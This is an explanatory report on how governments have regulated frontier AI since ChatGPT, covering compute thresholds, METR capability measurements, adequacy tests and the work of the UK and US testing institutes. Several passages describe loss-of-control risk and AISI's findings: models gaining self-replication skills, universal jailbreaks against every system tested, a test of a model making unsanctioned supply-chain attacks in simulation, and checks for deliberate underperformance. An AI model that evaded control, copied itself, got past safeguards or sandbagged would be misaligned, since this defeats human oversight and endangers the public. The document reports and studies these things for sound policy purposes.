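# How governments have responded to frontier AI since ChatGPT, and whether the response has been adequate

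## What governments faced after ChatGPT

Governments have responded to frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, with laws, executive orders, testing bodies, company pledges and international declarations meant to limit its dangers. Nearly all of these came after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes prose and computer code on request. Officials had argued about AI for years, but mostly about single uses such as face recognition, hiring or credit scoring, whereas ChatGPT could be used for many tasks. Within months OpenAI and its rivals were selling access to stronger models, and governments had to decide what, if anything, to require of these companies.

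### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, code and images, and it can translate a contract, debug a program or plan an experiment without separate training for each task. Other businesses build products on it. GPT-4 was the strongest publicly available model in March 2023 but would not count as a frontier model today.

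A statute needs a firmer test than "most capable of its time", and legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk". California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and so did the sponsors of a Utah bill and of the FRONTIER Act in the US House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

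A leading data-centre chip of 2022 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so it would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶. Ten thousand such chips would need 116 days, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at their peak. Only a company with a very large budget can do this, so the threshold does not affect universities and small firms. A developer can also calculate the total from the number of chips and the length of the run before training starts, when no one yet knows what the model can do.

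Compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Better training methods achieve the same performance with fewer operations, and a small model trained on a large model's answers can gain much of its capability. Some models improve by using more computation on each answer, which a training threshold does not count. Lawmakers have therefore added other criteria. A Utah proposal would have placed the heaviest duties on developers that earn at least $500 million a year, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's compute threshold.

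### The harms that the laws have in view

Frontier laws deal with a few severe harms and leave most everyday complaints about AI, such as bias, privacy or copyright, to other rules. One severe harm is help with biological and chemical weapons, where the worry is that a model could coach an untrained person through steps that textbooks and search engines leave unclear. Another is cyberattack, because a model that finds flaws in software and writes working code to exploit them could let a small group do what used to take a skilled team. The least familiar is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it and evades their attempts to correct or stop it.

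California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of one of these kinds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used much the same categories, and the EU's list also includes large-scale manipulation of people. In each case the regulator is concerned with what a model could do in the wrong hands or without supervision. Ordinary users would never see these capabilities, so someone has to test for them.

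### How fast the models improved

METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has produced the most often quoted measurements of the pace of AI progress. Its suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled people on tasks from the suite, then has AI agents attempt each task several times. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success.

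METR (2026) gives the curve as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon and often much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was just under twelve hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

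In the table that METR (2026) published in January, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had a horizon of 60 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 320 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed at nearly 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed several governments that spring, at 16 hours or more. The horizon had grown about 270-fold, or eight doublings, in a little over three years.

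METR estimates that models' time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. If a law takes two years to draft, pass and bring into force, horizons would grow about 11-fold in that time at the slower rate and about 48-fold at the faster one. The trend may not hold over any given two years.

METR (2026) describes a time horizon as an amount of human labour, so a horizon of 16 hours does not mean that a model can work alone for 16 hours. In its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR adds that the human comparison is someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and that the tasks are tidier than real work, with success criteria that a computer can check. On the day it added Mythos Preview, METR also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

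The longest time horizons are uncertain for other reasons too. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the rest. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a penalty term in its statistical model that had made every fitted curve too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older ones less, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are somewhat too high. The choice of tasks matters more than this error. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction. Still, halving the latest figure would remove one of the eight doublings.

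The statistician Fithian (2026) objects to the scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, he recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If he is right, METR's series overstates the progress of 2023 and 2024, and the gains since then, on harder tasks, represent more progress than the earlier ones.

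In November 2026 METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that progress stayed exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer and was weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. These results offer governments little reassurance about cyberattacks, because a break-in either works or fails, which makes it a checkable task.

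### The rules in place in November 2022

Existing law covered almost none of this when ChatGPT appeared. The European Union had a draft AI Act from April 2021, built around uses of AI rather than models. Britain relied on regulators for particular sectors: the Information Commissioner for personal data, the medicines regulator for software in medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority for lenders. None was responsible for general-purpose models as such. In the United States, Congress had passed no law on the safety of AI models. In October 2022, the White House had published a non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and the Commerce Department had restricted exports of advanced chips to China. No government had an office to test general-purpose models before release.

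### What a state can do

Governments started with a choice of instruments but little experience of using any of them on this kind of software. The most direct is to test the models. Government bodies called safety institutes do this, and in pre-deployment testing their staff examine a model before the public can use it. Unless a law compels the developer to give them access, the developer has to agree to it. In June 2026 President Trump asked companies to give the US government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The process is voluntary (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*).

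Reporting duties require less of the state. With incident reporting, a developer must tell an authority about a serious failure within a set time, such as the 15 days in Utah's HB 286. That bill would also have made large developers publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". An authority learns from such reports what has gone wrong, but it needs further powers to intervene.

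Binding law can supply that power, backed by fines, but it is slow, and in a federal country it leads to disputes over who may legislate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered one attempt in the US House to preempt state laws, meaning to displace them with federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that by November a sponsor of the House's FRONTIER Act had moved to "floor preemption", which displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one.

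Voluntary commitments are public promises, not enforced by any law, that companies make to a government. They need no legislative vote, so a government can get them within weeks. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, which includes promises of internal controls and outside audits. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such promises can over time shape what courts and customers regard as reasonable conduct, even for firms that did not sign.

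Governments can act fastest through executive and emergency orders. Biden based part of his 2023 order on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry, which let him require developers to report to the government without a new law from Congress. A successor can undo an order just as quickly. Some orders also require little. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) records an order, also of 29 September, in which Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and put no duty on any company.

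Elections have driven several of the reversals, and more reversals may follow. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. The form that new AI legislation will take is still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Accord now has deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

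### Main measures, November 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Government | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2022 | None | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 31 Mar 2023 | Italy | Data-protection authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data; ChatGPT goes offline there | Service returned on 28 April |
| 21 Jul 2023 | United States | Seven companies make voluntary commitments on safety and testing | Eight more joined in September |
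| 15 Aug 2023 | China | Interim rules on public generative AI services take effect | In force |
| 30 Oct 2023 | United States | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties above 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Britain and 27 other countries, with the EU | Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks; Britain announces its AI Safety Institute | Renamed AI Security Institute, February 2025 |
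| 21 May 2024 | Britain and South Korea | Sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks, documents on severe risks and how they will handle them | Voluntary |
| 1 Aug 2024 | European Union | AI Act enters into force | Duties apply in stages |
| 29 Sep 2024 | California | Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a frontier safety bill | SB 53 followed a year later |
| 20 Jan 2025 | United States | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | |
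| 3 Jun 2025 | United States | AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | |
| 1 Jul 2025 | United States | Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | Preemption returned by executive order in December |
| 2 Aug 2025 | European Union | Duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply | Act sets 2 August 2026 for the Commission's enforcement powers |
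| 29 Sep 2025 | California | Newsom signs SB 53 | In force from 1 January 2026 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | United States | Executive Order 14365 directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | |
| Dec 2025 | New York | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act on frontier models | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| During 2026 | Illinois | State passes its own frontier AI law | |
| 22 Jan 2026 | South Korea | AI Basic Act takes effect | |
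| 12 Feb 2026 | United States | White House writes to Utah's senate leader against HB 286 | Bill died |
| 20 Mar 2026 | United States | White House proposes a "minimally burdensome" national standard to Congress | |
| 2 Jun 2026 | United States | Trump signs an order for voluntary government review of frontier models before release | |
| 4 Jun 2026 | United States | House members release a draft with three-year preemption of state AI laws | 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze |
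| 23 Jul 2026 | United States | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Trahan announced floor preemption on 19 November |
| 29 Sep 2026 | United States | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary |
| 29 Sep 2026 | United States | Executive Order 14434 changes the official term for AI | No duties on companies |
| 3 Dec 2026 | United States | Officials and Accord signatories set dates: external auditor by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | |

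## Criteria for an adequate response

Between March 2023 and December 2026, governments adopted, proposed or reversed more than twenty measures on frontier AI. The number of measures is a poor guide to whether governments responded adequately, because companies can sometimes obey a new law without changing their behavior, and changes in their behavior may not make anyone safer.

### Laws, conduct and outcomes

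Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how to tell whether rules work, describes regulation in *Regulation Is a Verb* (2023) as a two-step process that changes behaviour and then improves outcomes. Both steps come after the government's own acts, such as passing a law, setting a budget or hiring staff. An observer therefore has to look separately at what the government did, whether companies behaved differently as a result, and whether the risk to the public fell. A company might, for example, test a model for help with pathogens when it would otherwise have skipped the test, and the risk could still stay the same.

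A law that requires developers to publish a safety framework may change little on the day it takes effect. Sixteen companies had already promised in May 2024 to publish one, before any American state required it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that the strictest state bills failed and that the ones that became law mirror what the industry already did. Such a law matters later, if a company under commercial pressure wants to drop its framework and can no longer do so legally.

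Most trackers of AI governance record only what governments themselves do. Stanford's AI Index counts laws and mentions of AI in legislatures, and Georgetown's AGORA collection holds more than 950 governance documents. Such counts give a symbolic statute the same weight as one backed by inspectors and fines. Oxford Insights scores 195 governments on their readiness for AI, which measures their capacity to act but not whether they use it.

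The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a finer scheme, which The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes as a chain of inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes. For a government testing institute, the inputs would be its budget and staff, the processes its testing methods, the outputs its reports, and the outcomes whatever developers and attackers do differently afterwards. The scheme distinguishes a policy that exists only on paper from one that is funded. The OECD designed it to judge procedures for making rules, such as cost-benefit analysis, so applying it to AI law goes beyond its original purpose.

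The last link, showing that a rule caused a change, is the hardest to establish. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese ranked randomised experiments as the best way to do this, followed by statistical studies that control for other influences and then matched case studies. None of these suits frontier AI well. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most sell them in many countries, so a major law reaches nearly all of them at once and leaves no comparison group. Where companies do differ, it is by their own choice. For example, more than twenty signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps model providers show compliance with the AI Act, while Meta declined (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). If the signatories turned out to test more carefully, that might be because careful companies were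 more likely to sign.

Coglianese says evaluators should measure the ultimate problem wherever they can, but they cannot do this for catastrophes that have never happened. Conduct is the closest observable thing to the outcome, and inferring lower risk from safer conduct remains a matter of judgement.

### Six tests

Bank regulators have a working standard of adequacy because the Basel accords translate the goal of safe banks into capital ratios that an auditor can check. No equivalent exists for AI, though two papers from 2023 contain most of what one would need.

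In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, released in 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors called society's response "incommensurate" with the rapid, transformative progress that many experts thought possible. They argued that existing initiatives lacked the institutions to prevent recklessness and misuse, and barely dealt with autonomous systems. Their judgement predates the EU's AI Act entering into force and any frontier AI law in California or New York, so it is a baseline for the years that followed.

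*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and models spread quickly through copying, leaks and theft. To address these, it proposes a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Some of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which had an interest in how the regime was designed. One, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, also signed the *Science* paper, so the two papers are not fully independent, though Anderljung and colleagues worried far more about regulating too early.

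Speed means policy lag, the number of days from a development to the date a measure addressing it takes effect. The lag can be converted into doublings of METR's time horizon. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to write rules in advance that would apply automatically once a model reached a set capability, with lighter requirements if progress slowed. Such a rule could have no lag.

One way to measure coverage is to count how many of the frontier models released in a given year fall under an enforceable duty, and to record at what stage and for which harms it applies. Bengio and colleagues complained that early measures left out military systems and systems still in development. The development stage matters because a model can be stolen before its release and because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, developers already use unreleased models internally. Similar laws can differ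 considerably in coverage. CSIS found that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers, whereas California's failed SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

Binding force can be judged by what an authority can do to a developer that refuses to comply, and whether it has ever done it. Anderljung and colleagues describe options of increasing strength, from voluntary certification, to a supervisory authority that can publicise violations, impose fines and shut a company out of the market, to licences for releasing a model or even for developing one. They would reserve licensing for the highest risks and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license or halt development, and developers to carry the burden of proof through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that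 a model's risks stay within agreed limits. A year without fines may mean that every company complied or that no one checked, so the record of enforcement needs careful reading.

An authority's capacity to carry out checks can be judged by its technical staff, its budget, how many models it examines before release and how deep its access to them is. Bengio and colleagues asked that, from the start of development, outside auditors be allowed to retrain a model and have "white-box" access to it, meaning access to its internal workings as well as its answers. They expected regulators to need far more money and talent than almost any plan then provided. Anderljung and colleagues add that regulators need expertise because those that depend on companies for their understanding are easier for those companies to capture. Uuk reports that the EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees in July 2026,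 while the Commission had planned for 140 or more. That total includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so it is an upper limit on the number who could evaluate a model.

A measure's durability depends on who can undo it and by what procedure. Biden's executive order lasted 448 days, while repealing the AI Act would require a new law agreed by the European Parliament and the member states. A rule can also be too durable. Anderljung and colleagues warn that the law could ossify around an early and poor understanding of the technology, so the test should also include when a measure was last revised. Uuk considers the EU's Code of Practice a solution, since officials can update it without reopening the law. He is partly defending his own work, because he helped shape the Act's rules on general-purpose models at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks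 from technology.

Proportion is how a measure's costs compare with the harm it prevents. Coglianese's essay in The Regulatory Review offers three indicators. Impact is the change in the problem, and cost-effectiveness is the cost of achieving a given impact. Net benefit, which he generally prefers, is all of a rule's good effects minus all its bad ones. Only net benefit can be negative when a rule achieves its aim, so it is the one that can reveal overreaction.

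Signs of overreaction include useful products being withheld from the public, small developers leaving the market, and academics abandoning harmless research. Anderljung and colleagues add that regulation can strengthen the largest companies and burden research meant to make AI reliable. Bengio and colleagues, who are alarmed about AI, would still spare small, predictable models undue bureaucracy. Nobody can put a convincing dollar value on an averted catastrophe, so evaluators often have to judge cost-effectiveness instead, for example by the cost of each independent test of a frontier model.

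A government can do well on one criterion at the expense of another. Italy's data-protection authority acted on ChatGPT 121 days after its release, faster than any legislature, because it used privacy law that was already in force. But its order dealt with personal data and did not address the severe harms. Governments that rely on voluntary commitments also gain speed, but the commitments are not binding.

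### The speed test worked through

The European Commission's enforcement powers over model providers apply from 2 August 2026, 1,341 days after ChatGPT's release. These powers let the Commission demand information, require providers to reduce risks, remove models from the market and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Across METR's full data series, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 196.5 days. On that trend, it would double 6.8 times over those 1,341 days, making the tasks about 113 times longer.

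The American response to Claude Mythos Preview looks far quicker. Anthropic gave a restricted group access to the model in April 2026. CSIS reports that the White House then began, for the first time under Trump, to explore government review of the most capable models before release. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, 33 to 62 days after the group got access, depending on the day in April one counts from. With a doubling every four months, that is at most about half a doubling.

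The two results measure different things, because the EU date marks a power to punish, while companies may decline the invitation that the American date marks. There is no result for the first binding federal duty to submit models for testing, because Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. The table shows how much the figures depend on the dates and doubling time chosen.

| From | To | Days | Doublings at 196.5 days | Doublings at 131 days |
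|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy's order, 31 March 2023 | 121 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT | EU model duties apply, 2 August 2025 | 976 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT | EU enforcement powers, 2 August 2026 | 1,341 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| ChatGPT | EU deadline for models already on sale before August 2025, 2 August 2027 | 1,706 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | 33–62 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–0.5 |

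METR's 131-day rate fits the years in question better because it covers only the period since 2023, so the full-series rate makes the EU look better than it should. Fithian's objection to METR's scale, if correct, would make the EU look better, because the doublings of 2023 and 2024 would count for less.

People disagree more about the start date than about the rate. Uuk argues that ChatGPT only made an existing gap in the draft impossible to ignore, since his institute and others had pointed it out in a public consultation in August 2021. Counting from that warning makes the lag five years, or about nine doublings at the slower rate. Anderljung and colleagues, however, judged in July 2023 that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that severely threatened public safety. Someone who agrees, and who regards Mythos as the first model to need such rules, would start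 counting in April 2026. By that count, the EU's duties arrived eight months early and its enforcement powers no more than four months late.

Task length is a weak proxy for risk. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so they provide little evidence about biological weapons. A doubling from two minutes to four may add no danger, whereas a smaller gain could be enough for a model to help an amateur complete an attack. Specific abilities can also improve abruptly while overall performance rises smoothly, although researchers dispute how often this happens, and a released model can gain new abilities when users connect it to tools or train it further. Harm also depends on how well defenders can use the same abilities. Anderljung and colleagues note that software that finds security flaws might help the people who repair them more than those who exploit them.

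The speed at which capabilities spread is another measure of whether governments acted in time, and one more closely tied to misuse. Anderljung and colleagues found that other groups commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced model within one to two years. Leaks spread models faster. Users posted Meta's LLaMA model on public websites within a week of its limited release to researchers in February 2023. Even at the one-to-two-year pace, 1,341 days is enough for two to four rounds of copying. Licences and testing requirements are much less useful once copies are widely available.

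### How large the risk is

All six tests need a pass mark, and the right mark depends on how large the risk is, which is disputed. Suppose an accident costing H has a yearly probability p, and a regulation costing C a year lowers that probability by a fraction r. The regulation pays for itself when p × r × H is greater than C. If, for illustration, the accident would cost $100 billion and the regulation costs $100 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability is 1% a year. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% expects only $10 million of benefit a year and calls the regulation an overreaction, while someone who puts it at 5% expects $500 million and would support a regulation several times as expensive. They can disagree about whether the regulation is adequate even if they agree on every fact about it.

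| Test | Pass mark if the risk is small | Pass mark if the risk is large |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Rules follow evidence of harm, and a lag of several years is acceptable | Rules are in force before the next generation of models |
| Coverage | Released products in sensitive uses | Every frontier developer, including models it uses only internally |
| Binding force | Published promises, with ordinary liability law behind them | Fines, licences and a power to halt development |
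| Capacity | A few experts within existing regulators | A specialist body with full access from the start of development |
| Durability | Easy to amend or repeal | Able to survive a change of government |
| Proportion | Fails if it delays useful products or shields large companies from rivals | Fails if it leaves a severe danger in place to save a modest cost |

Part of the disagreement is about which mistakes a society can undo. Bengio and colleagues hold that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation", because losing control of an autonomous system could be irreversible, while a government can relax a rule that turns out to be too strict. They don't estimate the size of either harm. A sceptic can reply that bad rules are also hard to remove, since companies that adapt to them gain an advantage over newcomers and then defend the rules. Repealing a rule also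 can't undo the harm to patients whose treatments arrived years late because a regulator held up a useful model. Bengio and colleagues agree that carefully managed AI could help to cure diseases, so the argument is over how much their safeguards would delay such benefits.

Someone unsure of the estimate still has a reason to accept some measures now. Incident reports, whistleblower protections and government tests are much less burdensome than licensing, and they produce the evidence that would settle the disagreement. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that governments start with standards and visibility for much the same reason, and set conditions for stricter measures.

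Bengio and colleagues propose rules that tighten only when a model reaches a stated capability. These should also appeal to both sides, because sceptics expect the stricter requirements not to take effect. But it is hard to tell when a model has reached the threshold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, since the capability may appear in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. They therefore ask for large safety margins, which would tighten the rules well before the danger point. Sceptics will want narrow margins because they doubt the danger.

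## Government institutes that test AI models

The United States announced a public institute to test frontier models on 1 November 2023, and Britain announced its own the next day, about eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Neither country passed a law to create its institute, and neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. Companies have still given them early access to some of the most capable models, and much of what governments know about the dangers of those models comes from the institutes.

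### Founding, money and staff

Britain's institute began as a temporary taskforce, announced in April 2023 with £100 million in government funding. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, hired researchers from AI companies and universities, and in November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry and lacks the legal independence of a regulator such as the Financial Conduct Authority. This made it quick to set up, but it also means a minister could reorganise or close it without asking Parliament.

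By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Mint's *AI oversight*, a favourable opinion column, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and calls it the best-funded agency of its kind. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough for more than three and a half years at that rate. In October 2026 the Chancellor announced a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

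The Commerce Department put the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. The institute's first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had founded the nonprofit from which METR grew. The institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that budget pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

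Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. Without a law establishing it, the body's existence depends on the Commerce Department. A draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have established it in law and given it $300 million over three years, ten times its present rate of funding (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

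### New names and remits

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work has changed less than the new name suggests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, still includes research on persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, and a chapter on loss of control.

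The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, told it to assess foreign models as well as American ones, and asked it to resist foreign rules that would burden American companies. Its tests concentrate on what NIST calls demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, a list that does not include loss of control.

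In autumn 2026, after President Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). As TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out, the order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, so the centre's third name did not by itself widen its remit.

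### How a test before release works

The American institute tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies that develop them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The administration has not published the terms, but *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the companies agreed to provide models with few or no guardrails and to do joint research on evaluations and ways of reducing risk. AISI also relies on voluntary agreements, including a research memorandum with Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

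The testers then receive a version of the model that customers don't get. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block harmful ones. With these switched off, testers can measure what the model could do for someone who had found a way around them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test that AISI ran before the model's public release, with its cyber classifiers turned off. The product on sale may therefore behave differently. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and that customers got one with stricter safeguards.

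In the United States, a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) does the testing, and CAISI oversees it. The Commerce Department set up the group in November 2024, under President Biden. The group includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, so that people with access to classified knowledge about weapons can judge a model's answers. TRAINS has not disclosed its tests, but CAISI's published comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with its rivals gives some idea of the centre's methods. The comparison used nine public benchmarks in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, and one private test that had the model translate software from one programming language to another.

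AISI has described several kinds of tests. The cheapest are sets of questions and hacking puzzles that a computer can mark. For harder tasks, such as writing a laboratory procedure, AISI uses a scoring guide and has laboratories try out some of the results. Specialists also attack a model's safeguards. The most informative and most expensive tests are uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. AISI runs most automated tests ten times per model because a model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

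The software around a model also affects its score. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving a model's tools and instructions for cyber tasks, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as much text processing as the original. A test that lasts a few weeks can therefore understate what determined users will get the model to do over the following year.

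The developer and parts of government see AISI's results before the public does. The Prime Minister received its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before making a statement on 30 November 2026 about keeping AI under human control. AISI published the findings the next day, two weeks after OpenAI began selling the model. AISI keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret so that nobody can use them as instructions.

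After that, the developer has no legal duty to act. It can fix the weaknesses, delay the release or ignore the findings. Governments can still apply pressure. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, though DeepLearning.AI's account does not make clear whether the White House had the authority to stop the company.

### What the tests found

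By late 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems and found rapid gains in every area it tested. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, meaning those suited to someone with less than a year's experience. Two years later they completed 50% on average. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one cyber task at a level that normally takes a person more than ten years to reach.

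AISI tested models and people with doctorates or similar experience on more than 280 open-ended biology questions. The experts scored 38%. Models overtook them in 2024 and went on to score up to about 61%. On troubleshooting laboratory work, the experts averaged 44% and the best models scored roughly 83%.

An uplift study bears more directly on the fear that AI could help an amateur make a weapon. Non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a success rate of about 54% with the model. AISI also reports that novices with a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks in its internal studies, though it has published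 few details. These findings are still far from showing that an amateur could produce and spread a dangerous virus.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, meaning a method of getting past safeguards that works on many kinds of harmful request. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known trick to get answers about biological misuse from one model, but more than seven hours and a new technique for another model released six months later. AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection at several companies. Safeguards outside biology were often weaker, and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

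To assess the risk of losing control of AI, AISI tested skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as buying computing power or passing identity checks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on less than 5% of these tests, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They did better at obtaining money and computers than at installing copies and keeping them running, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. AISI had not found any model deliberately underperforming on a test without being told to.

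### Simulated break-ins in 2026

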